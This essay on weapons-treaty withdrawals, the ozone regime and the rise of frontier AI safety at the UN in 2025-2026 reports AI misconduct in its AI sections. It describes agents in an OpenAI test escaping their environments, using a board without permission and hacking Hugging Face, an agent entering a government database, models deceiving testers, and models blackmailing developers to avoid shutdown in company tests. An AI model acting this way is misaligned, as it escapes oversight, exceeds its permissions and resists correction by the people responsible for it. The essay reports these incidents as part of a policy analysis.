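In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later, but said the country faced no immediate military threat.

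The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, each six months after giving notice.

They have serious arguments for leaving. Russia never joined the treaty and has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. A small army defending a long border could use mines to slow an attack until allies arrived. The Red Cross study of 1996 found that armies had used mines responsibly under certain conditions, and these countries come close to meeting them because they have disciplined forces and the means to mark and map minefields. A member at war cannot leave until the fighting ends, so a government that fears invasion has a reason to leave before a war starts.

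Campaigners could quote these countries' own commanders in reply. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient weapons were available, that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that somebody would have to watch the minefields day and night. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not regard the mines as critical.

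These statements weaken the claim that the mines are essential, but they don't disprove it. The Estonian commander spoke only about the present, and the fighting in Ukraine had been changing. When the United States approved mines for Ukraine in November 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot, and that anti-personnel mines are more useful against them than against armour.

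Campaigners also made arguments about civilians and precedent. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric rejected the idea of a "safe" mine and warned that the global consensus was "starting to fracture". The campaign handed the five governments a petition with over 80,000 signatures, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement of concern. In *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), Human Rights Watch urged the remaining members to take "immediate and strong action". At least 22 of them expressed concern, but *Landmine Monitor 2025* describes the public reaction as "relatively muted".

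None of this changed the five governments' minds. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will start producing mines. Little in the governments' records suggested that they would leave the treaty. In October 2024, Finland and its Nordic neighbours urged every country to join it without delay, but less than six months later Finland announced that it was preparing to leave.

The treaty still has 162 members, because the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, praised Lebanon for joining despite grave threats to its own security, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Lebanon's decision shows that governments do not all respond to danger in the same way.

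### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not legally leave the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war ended. The treaty has no provision for suspension. It bans antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances" and does not let members make exceptions for themselves.

The Ukrainian government relies on a general rule of treaty law that a fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes release a state from its obligations. It says it joined the landmine treaty trusting the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine.

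The campaign's lawyers reply that this rule does not apply during armed conflict, citing Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That seems too strong, because Article 73 says that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, which leaves the issue open. Their better argument is that governments wrote the landmine treaty for wartime, so a member can hardly claim that nobody foresaw war. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object to the suspension, according to the Counter-IED Report.

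Military analysts thought that abandoning the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). But accepting Ukraine's suspension would set a precedent for any member at war, including one that had started the war.

Ukraine's compliance was already in doubt. It had asked for and received American mines in late 2024, while the treaty still fully bound it. Social media posts also suggest that Ukrainian groups have been 3D-printing mines for drones to drop, although the government says Ukraine does not produce mines. The Monitor found increasing signs that Ukrainian forces were using mines but could not tell how many.

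### Cluster munitions and the meeting in Laos

Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Its government argued that it should not give up a weapon that Russia was using freely. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined, so the exit brought Lithuania's policy into line with theirs. Campaigners feared that it would make other withdrawals easier. Less than two weeks after the exit took effect, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty.

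The remaining members held their review conference in Laos in autumn 2026, around the same time as the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva (Fruet, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2026). Laos was a fitting place to discuss the weapons' lasting effects because it probably has more unexploded bomblets than any other country.

In August, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reported new threats of cluster munition procurement and proliferation. The campaign's latest count shows a rise of almost 240% in casualties, according to MAG. The rise is from a fairly low base but is too large to dismiss. A review conference cannot stop a member from leaving, since the treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice.

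### Does stigma work on countries outside the treaties?

Supporters of these treaties have always argued that stigma would influence countries that refused to join. If they are right, those countries should make, sell and use fewer mines, and should be embarrassed when someone catches them.

More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. As many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Landmine Monitor still lists twelve countries as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines.

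Trade almost disappeared too. At least nine countries outside the treaty announced formal export moratoriums, and from 1999 until late 2024 the Monitor's researchers did not conclusively document any transfers between governments. But the American moratorium dates from October 1992, the month the campaign was founded, so the treaty can't have caused it. Demand may also have fallen because armies found other weapons, as Horowitz and Macdonald argue.

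The figures for stockpiles are much less convincing. The Monitor's estimate for countries outside the treaty fell from about 160 million mines in 1999 to perhaps less than 50 million. Nearly all of that fall could come from a revised figure for China rather than from the destruction of mines. The Monitor had once put China's stock at 110 million, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than 5 million.

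Most countries outside the treaty do not lay mines in a typical year, but Myanmar's army has done so every year since the Monitor began. Iran and North Korea have reportedly laid them along their borders. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine is the most widespread anywhere in decades.

The American landmine transfers to Ukraine in November and December 2024 are perhaps the clearest evidence against relying on stigma. The United States had observed a moratorium on exporting the mines for 32 years, and President Biden's 2022 policy also ruled out the transfers. The government announced the first transfer five days before a review conference of the landmine treaty. At least 29 countries expressed concern, but it announced the second within two weeks of the first. The United States had also been sending Ukraine cluster munitions since 2023.

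Governments still seem to feel some embarrassment about mines. The United States did not disclose how many it had sent or of what type. Cambodia denies laying mines, and Ukraine says it is investigating whether its soldiers used them. Support for the General Assembly's annual resolution on the treaty grew from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024, and no country voted against it until 2023. But a government can support a resolution without giving up anything, as Finland's example shows. Stigma probably discourages governments from making or selling a weapon they can do without, but it has much less effect on a government that thinks it may need the weapon to survive.

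### Ozone: a cheat caught from the air

Every UN member state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. A 2022 scientific assessment by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization projected that, under existing policies, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

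This agreement has also been violated. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as before. CFC-11 is a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The measurements implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, and suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

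The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based NGO that investigates environmental crime, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers to find out who was using the gas. Eighteen companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. They did so largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The agency published its findings that July.

Independent measurements soon supported what company employees had told undercover investigators, which was not ideal evidence on its own. In 2019 another group of scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

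The NGO identified which industry was using the gas, because air samples could show only where the gas was coming from. It did not discover the violation and had no power to stop it. The origin of the rest of the increase is still uncertain.

### Why has the ozone agreement lasted better?

The ban on CFCs held partly because substitutes gave chemical companies a commercial reason to support it. The Latvian commander pointed out that armies have alternatives to mines as well, but his government left the treaty anyway. Those alternatives are harder to test than a new refrigerant, because a full test would require a war.

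Whether funding helps an agreement hold depends more on what it pays for than on the amount. Governments spent $1.07 billion on mine clearance and related work in 2024, more than the ozone fund receives in a typical year. The ozone fund helps countries replace the chemicals they give up. Mine funding mostly pays for clearing up after wars, so it does nothing for a country like Estonia, which is worried about a future invasion. Mine funding is also vulnerable, since cuts by the United States and other donors have ended several programmes.

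The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also made staying out costly. Poland paid no comparable price for leaving the landmine treaty, beyond criticism.

The absence of a military rival probably matters most. Chinese factories that used CFC-11 undercut their competitors and did some damage to the ozone layer, but they did not make Germany want to produce CFCs again. When Russia lays mines, its neighbours feel less safe without mines of their own, which gives them a reason to violate the treaty or leave it. The factories were also breaking Chinese law, so their government could act against them without giving up anything it considered vital.

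These features arrived together, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. The ozone agreement has also never faced a test as severe as an invasion, because no government has had to choose between keeping its promise on CFCs and defending its territory.

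## How did the safety of advanced AI reach the United Nations?

Governments have no treaty on frontier AI, and until recently they hardly discussed it at the UN. In September 2022, only five delegations mentioned AI of any kind in the General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers did, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council also met to discuss the danger that people might lose control of the most capable systems. By then, governments had created a UN scientific panel and a regular forum on AI, partly to spread the technology's benefits.

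### From development to danger

António Guterres told the General Assembly in 2017 that AI could affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to the timeline in Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). For several years the UN's work on AI dealt mainly with development and ethics. Its telecommunications agency began an annual "AI for Good" summit in 2017, and its cultural agency, UNESCO, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Development was still the focus of two AI resolutions that the General Assembly passed without a vote in 2024, one led by the United States on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one led by China on helping poorer countries build their own capacity.

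Warnings about more extreme risks reached the UN in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Two weeks later, Guterres told reporters that the alarm was loudest among the people who had designed the technology, and mentioned the comparison with nuclear war.

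Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI that July. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China's delegate did not want AI to become a "runaway horse" and that the United States objected to using it for censorship or repression. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the United States held a second meeting in December 2024 and that other members organised informal sessions in between. These meetings covered AI and security in general, from disinformation to weapons.

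### A panel and a forum

In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund for poorer countries. The advisers did not recommend an international AI agency, but they thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

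Staff of one NGO, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, claim some credit for the panel. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say that the NGO sent the advisers a five-point plan that included such a panel and "informed the report's recommendations". The plan may have helped, but France and Canada had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, so the NGO was supporting an idea that governments already knew.

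The same month, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and promised in it to create both the panel and the dialogue. Negotiating the details took almost another year. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote.

The resolution limits what the panel and the dialogue can do. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence once a year, but they may not tell governments which policies to adopt. The dialogue is for exchanging views and cannot make rules. Neither covers military AI, which kept them separate from the talks on autonomous weapons. Even so, the United States turned against the panel. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United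 States and Paraguay opposed.

### The red lines call

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. AI red lines are proposed international limits on AI uses or behaviours that no developer or state may cross. Three groups organised the appeal: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which works on AI policy, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, including Hinton, Bengio, several Nobel laureates, former heads of government and some employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

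The signatories wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with effective means of enforcing them. They left governments to choose the lines, although the organisers suggested examples, such as bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without permission. Leaving the lines open made it easy for people with different worries to sign. It also left the hardest task, choosing the lines, to diplomats who had no forum for it.

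Two days later South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI. Guterres, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi gave the opening briefings, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Lee quoted Hinton, and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, predicted that "super-powerful AI" would soon flood people's lives and politics, according to the United Nations' official summary, *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that government and industry officials at that week's meetings spoke of the need for more international scrutiny. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

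### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue held its first full session, open to all 193 UN members, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Earlier that summer, G7 leaders had invited the heads of frontier AI companies to join them in Évian, France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

By then the scientific panel had warned in a preliminary report that AI could do catastrophic damage, either on its own or when used by people who meant harm, and that it was developing faster than governments could adapt. Bengio, now the panel's co-chair, told delegates that frontier models had deceived people in tests and could recognise when they were being tested.

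But extreme risks were one subject among many. Global Issues reports that Guterres asked for wider access in developing countries, renewable power for all data centres by 2030 and a pledge to protect children from harmful AI. According to Hickok and colleagues, he also announced a fund and a network for capacity building. These were probably more immediate concerns for most governments, which have no frontier AI company.

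Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and NGOs, co-led the discussion on safety in Geneva (*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, 2026). Other civil society groups used the occasion to publish proposals. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, launched a report that called for common safety standards, testing before release and the reporting of incidents within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026).

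Later that month, an incident during a test at OpenAI made the warnings much more concrete. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their testing environments, coordinated through a message board they had no permission to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

### Türk and the Norwegian-Finnish appeal

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He called on the countries that host AI developers or supply them to agree on red lines. AI that breaks out of a test or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off "is AI that is too powerful", he said. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that both had already happened, the escape in the Hugging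 Face incident and the blackmail in tests that several companies had published. Türk also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology, and planned to approach their companies directly.

Two weeks later, on Monday 21 September, 22 leaders published a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) names Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre as the appeal's initiators. Støre had done this kind of diplomacy before, when he started the Oslo process on cluster munitions as foreign minister.

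The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), states that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. It makes three requests:

1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise.
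3. **UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The first request is slightly odd, because the leaders addressed it to companies and only a government can make a test mandatory. The third goes further than Guterres's advisers did two years earlier, although a request to "explore" doesn't commit anyone to build anything. The leaders didn't mention a treaty or set a deadline.

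The first signatories came from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain was about to chair. By 6 November, seven weeks later, 30 countries and the European Union had endorsed the appeal, The Future Society reports. Some of the world's main AI developers are in countries that had stayed out at the start, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much of the industry any resulting rules would cover.

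### A week of speeches

In a briefing published the same Monday, the scientific panel described how the Hugging Face incident had unfolded and warned that safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday, in his last address to the annual debate, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Stubb and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted stronger controls, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology.

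The count of 128 speeches shows how widely AI was discussed in the debate, but it includes every kind of mention. A president who asked for help with data centres is counted the same as one who feared losing control of a machine. The UN's summary mentions control, accountability and fair access but does not give the number of speakers who raised each. The increase also looks larger because the earlier debate, with only five mentions, took place two months before ChatGPT appeared.

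### The Security Council meets on frontier AI

France held the Security Council's presidency in September, which allowed it to choose a subject for a ministerial meeting. On 23 September, France's foreign minister chaired a briefing on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation calls the briefing the Council's first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control.

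The Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to explain why the subject belonged there. It argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed an example of a different risk, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

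Three company leaders spoke: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company hacked in July. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that competing governments would have to cooperate. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also asked for a licensing system for frontier AI.

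Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His objection leaves room for talks and bilateral deals between governments, but it rules out the kind of institution that Norway, Finland and their partners wanted to explore.

China took the opposite position. It has long supported a central role for the UN in governing AI, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, to be based in Shanghai. But China was not on the first list of signatories to the Norwegian-Finnish appeal. A government can favour global governance and still dislike a text written by others, especially one that asks companies to open their models to outside evaluators.

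### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China reached a small agreement of their own that week. Economic officials from the two countries first met in New York to discuss early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and at the end of the visit the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

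The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" because Trump dislikes it. Beijing called it an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side, and they match in substance. The next exchange was due in November.

The public statements gave few details. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) calls China's one-page version light on specifics and says the summit produced no major breakthrough. The arrangement does not restrict what either country may build. It may still help if an AI system from one country attacks computers in the other, because a government that receives a quick explanation is less likely to treat an accident as a deliberate attack.

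Presidents Xi and Trump did not agree on how worrying AI is. Xi said it must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). They could still agree on a communication channel because neither had to accept the other's view of the danger or submit to a third party.

### What campaigners asked for

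On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published a response to the leaders' appeal. The first two had helped to organise the red lines call, and AI Safety Connect arranges meetings on AI safety at the UN. Their response, *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026), asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until developers can do it safely. It argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improvement would widen the gap.

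Frontier AI companies had already named self-improvement as a danger, but each sets its own limit and judges for itself whether it has reached that limit. The three groups wanted governments to turn these private limits into one common threshold that independent experts could verify.

| | Red lines call, September 2025 | Leaders' appeal, 21 September 2026 | Campaigners' statement, 24 September 2026 |
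|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI | Red lines, which governments would choose | None specified, but AI must stay under human control | Limit self-improvement until it is safe |
| Outside checks | Effective enforcement | Testing before release and independent evaluation | Auditors who set the scope of tests and may publish the results |
| Incidents | Not the main subject | Shared reporting of serious cases | Fast public reporting, and means of shutting systems down |
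| New institution | Left open | Explore one | Negotiate one that can verify compliance |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None | Start negotiations now |

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the campaigners' statement. Most of the organisations specialise in AI. Neither of Carpenter's two gatekeepers, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, was among them.

One signatory, the Future of Life Institute, published its own demands. Its president, Aguirre, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt the most dangerous research. Its policy director, Brakel, then replied directly to the Norwegian-Finnish text in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). Another appeal, in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations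 and experts call for a global moratorium*, sought a worldwide halt to frontier AI. Campaigners agreed that the leaders had asked for too little but differed on what to demand.

### October to December

Several follow-up steps came in the autumn, mostly outside the UN. In a declaration made in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Stubb joined the meeting by video. The pledges closely resemble the first two requests in the leaders' appeal.

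Norway also kept working on frontier AI safety. It announced that this would be its main priority when it leads digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November it signed a statement of intent with Britain, one of the governments missing from the September list. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers AI security, international governance, computing power and defence. Norwegian officials will seek closer cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The statement is not binding, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), but the two governments plan a more specific memorandum.

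None of this created a new UN process. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, after Guterres leaves office. He put more effort into AI than any previous Secretary-General, and his successor may have other priorities.

### What did civil society cause?

The signatories to the Norwegian-Finnish appeal first cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real computers, and then warnings from "leading scientists and executives". They did not mention NGOs or the red lines call. Politicians choose the reasons that sound best, so the text does not prove why they acted, but other accounts give similar reasons. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes AI's prominence that week to incidents in which people had lost control of AI systems and to warnings from company insiders.

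Comparing September 2025 with September 2026 supports this explanation. In both years campaigners published an appeal during the General Assembly, and Bengio briefed the Security Council. The Council held a general debate in 2025, but its 2026 meeting was specifically about frontier AI safety and came just after 22 leaders had signed a joint text. The largest changes in between were the incidents and the behaviour of the companies. By then Altman and Amodei had both called for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). A hacked company and two chief executives asking for restraint are harder for a minister to dismiss than an NGO's forecast.

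Two years are too few to support a firm comparison, though. AI systems had also become more capable, and campaigners had spent another year talking to diplomats. Such conversations seldom leave a public record. Finland's presidential office credits Stubb and Støre, but its announcement probably wouldn't have mentioned lobbyists even if they had helped.

The appeal's content gives some evidence about the campaigners' influence. Think tanks had been proposing independent testing and incident reporting for some time, including in Geneva that July. But officials and companies had discussed similar measures, so nobody can tell from the wording whose version the leaders used. The leaders left out the demand that most clearly belonged to civil society, which was for red lines by the end of 2026. Their "capability thresholds" come closest, but if AI crossed one, states would only meet to talk. Türk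 did ask for red lines, a year after the campaigners had popularised the phrase, so their influence on his wording is more plausible.

The evidence that civil society influenced the UN is stronger for 2023. A non-profit organised the statement that compared AI with nuclear war, and Guterres repeated the comparison within two weeks. But the statement attracted attention largely because the heads of the leading companies had signed it, so it is hard to separate the non-profit's influence from that of the industry's own warnings.

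Bengio is even harder to classify. He signed the red lines call as a private scientist, briefed the Security Council in both years and co-chaired the panel that explained the Hugging Face incident to diplomats. Haas had the same difficulty with ozone, because the network of experts he studied included some of the negotiators. The experts had access partly because governments had invited them.

Governments and UN officials deserve much of the credit for the UN's AI institutions. Guterres raised the subject six years before the open letters of 2023 and appointed the advisers, and the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue almost a year before the escape at OpenAI. The incident was more useful to people who wanted action because the UN already had an official group of scientists who could investigate it and publish their findings on the day the leaders' appeal appeared.

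The incidents and the companies' warnings therefore probably explain why frontier AI rose so quickly up the UN agenda in September 2026, and Støre, Stubb and the French government decided what form the response took. Scientists and NGOs had already made the danger familiar and supplied some of the vocabulary. Without their work, governments might have treated the Hugging Face hack as an ordinary cybersecurity problem, though the public record supports this only as a plausible guess.

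### No mandate to negotiate

Frontier AI has completed the first of the four steps towards a UN agreement, since leaders now talk about it constantly. It reached the second step, a discussion mandate, with the August 2025 resolution, and so has not been a neglected risk since then. However, the mandate is so broad that delegates at the Global Dialogue can spend as much time on data centres and education as on the loss of human control.

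The more dramatic meetings of 2026 added less than they seemed to. Türk's speech did not oblige the Human Rights Council to continue the discussion. The Security Council briefing gave the subject its most powerful audience so far, but the next country to hold the presidency can choose another topic. The leaders' appeal is a statement by its signatories, not a decision of any UN body.

No UN body has a mandate to negotiate limits on frontier AI. The Council of Europe, which is not part of the UN, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a model may become. In their September statement, the three groups still asked governments to "open negotiations", and the pledges that followed in Paris and Oslo did not start any. As of early December 2026, the deadline in the red lines call is less than four weeks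 away, and governments will almost certainly miss it.

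## Which lessons carry over to diplomacy on advanced AI?

Researchers have compared frontier AI with civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and several kinds of arms control, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Ozone, landmines and autonomous weapons are a useful test of which lessons carry over to AI because the first two led to treaties and the third has not.

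| Condition | Ozone | Landmines | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Forecasts of skin cancer | Thousands of survivors | Few that anyone can identify | Hacked organisations; the worst harm is a forecast |
| Definable object | Listed chemicals | A device that its victim sets off | A function | Computing power is countable, capability much less so |
| Sponsor states | United States | Canada | None committed | Norway and Finland, so far only for an appeal |
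| Substitutes | Yes, and profitable | Other weapons | Few where jamming cuts radio links | None for a more capable model |
| Value without leading powers | Little in the long run | High where members clear land | Limited | Very little for limits on development |
| Verification | Air samples, trade records | Government reports, NGO monitoring | Hard to see from outside | Large data centres are traceable, small ones are not |
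| Years from campaign to treaty | 13 (Montreal) | 5 | None after 13 | Unknown, but the technology changes within months |

### Victims, definitions and sponsors

Landmine survivors could tell diplomats what had happened to them. In 2026, AI agents hacked a company and got into a government database, but AI campaigners have no comparable witnesses to bring to a conference. The harm they fear most is still a forecast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

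Supporters of limits can reply that governments also agreed to cut CFCs based on a forecast, but that forecast relied on chemical reactions that Molina and Rowland could write down and other scientists could test. Nobody can test a survey of opinion that way. The incidents are better evidence because they show what AI systems have done, though companies hold most of the records.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California define which AI training to restrict by how much computing power it uses. Their draft treaty bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². The treaty on cluster munitions similarly relied on the number and weight of bomblets instead of their failure rates. Restricting AI by its capabilities would revive the argument about whose tests to believe.

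Unlike a weight threshold for bomblets, a fixed computing threshold for AI would permit more capable systems over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, much as the Montreal Protocol's members tightened their schedules. The threshold is already strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow.

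Frontier AI has stronger sponsorship than autonomous weapons. Norway and Finland started the leaders' appeal, and Støre has launched a treaty process before. But neither country has offered to host negotiations, and neither has a leading AI developer. In the ozone talks, the main sponsor was also one of the largest producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, so it could carry out much of what it proposed.

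### Cost, inspection and time

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a developer that gives up a more capable AI model has no equivalent product to sell. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, but they acknowledge that it would still mean forgoing useful advances, imposing costs on industry and investors, and giving up the American lead.

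Some developers might accept limits that also bound their rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). DuPont supported an international freeze on CFCs after a lawsuit had made controls at home more likely. A bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, could have a similar effect on AI companies, though a planned bill is a much weaker threat than a deadline that a court can enforce. Khanna's bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

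Verification is harder than it was for ozone. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 because the gas spread through the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Scher and colleagues consider the chips used for training traceable because they are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them. Their draft would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the threshold for monitoring and four years to reach the threshold for the ban.

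Research needs far less computing power than training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that developers could have worked out about half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models on fewer than eight such chips. Scher knows of no method that would find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

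Time may be the least favourable condition for AI diplomacy. The landmine and cluster munition processes each took about 15 months from first conference to treaty, after years of preparation. An AI agreement could also weaken after governments signed it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed development would catch up, and the less time the leader would have to respond. The two countries therefore need more monitoring as the pause goes on, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause for one of them.

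| Gan's scenario | How long both countries gain from the pause |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

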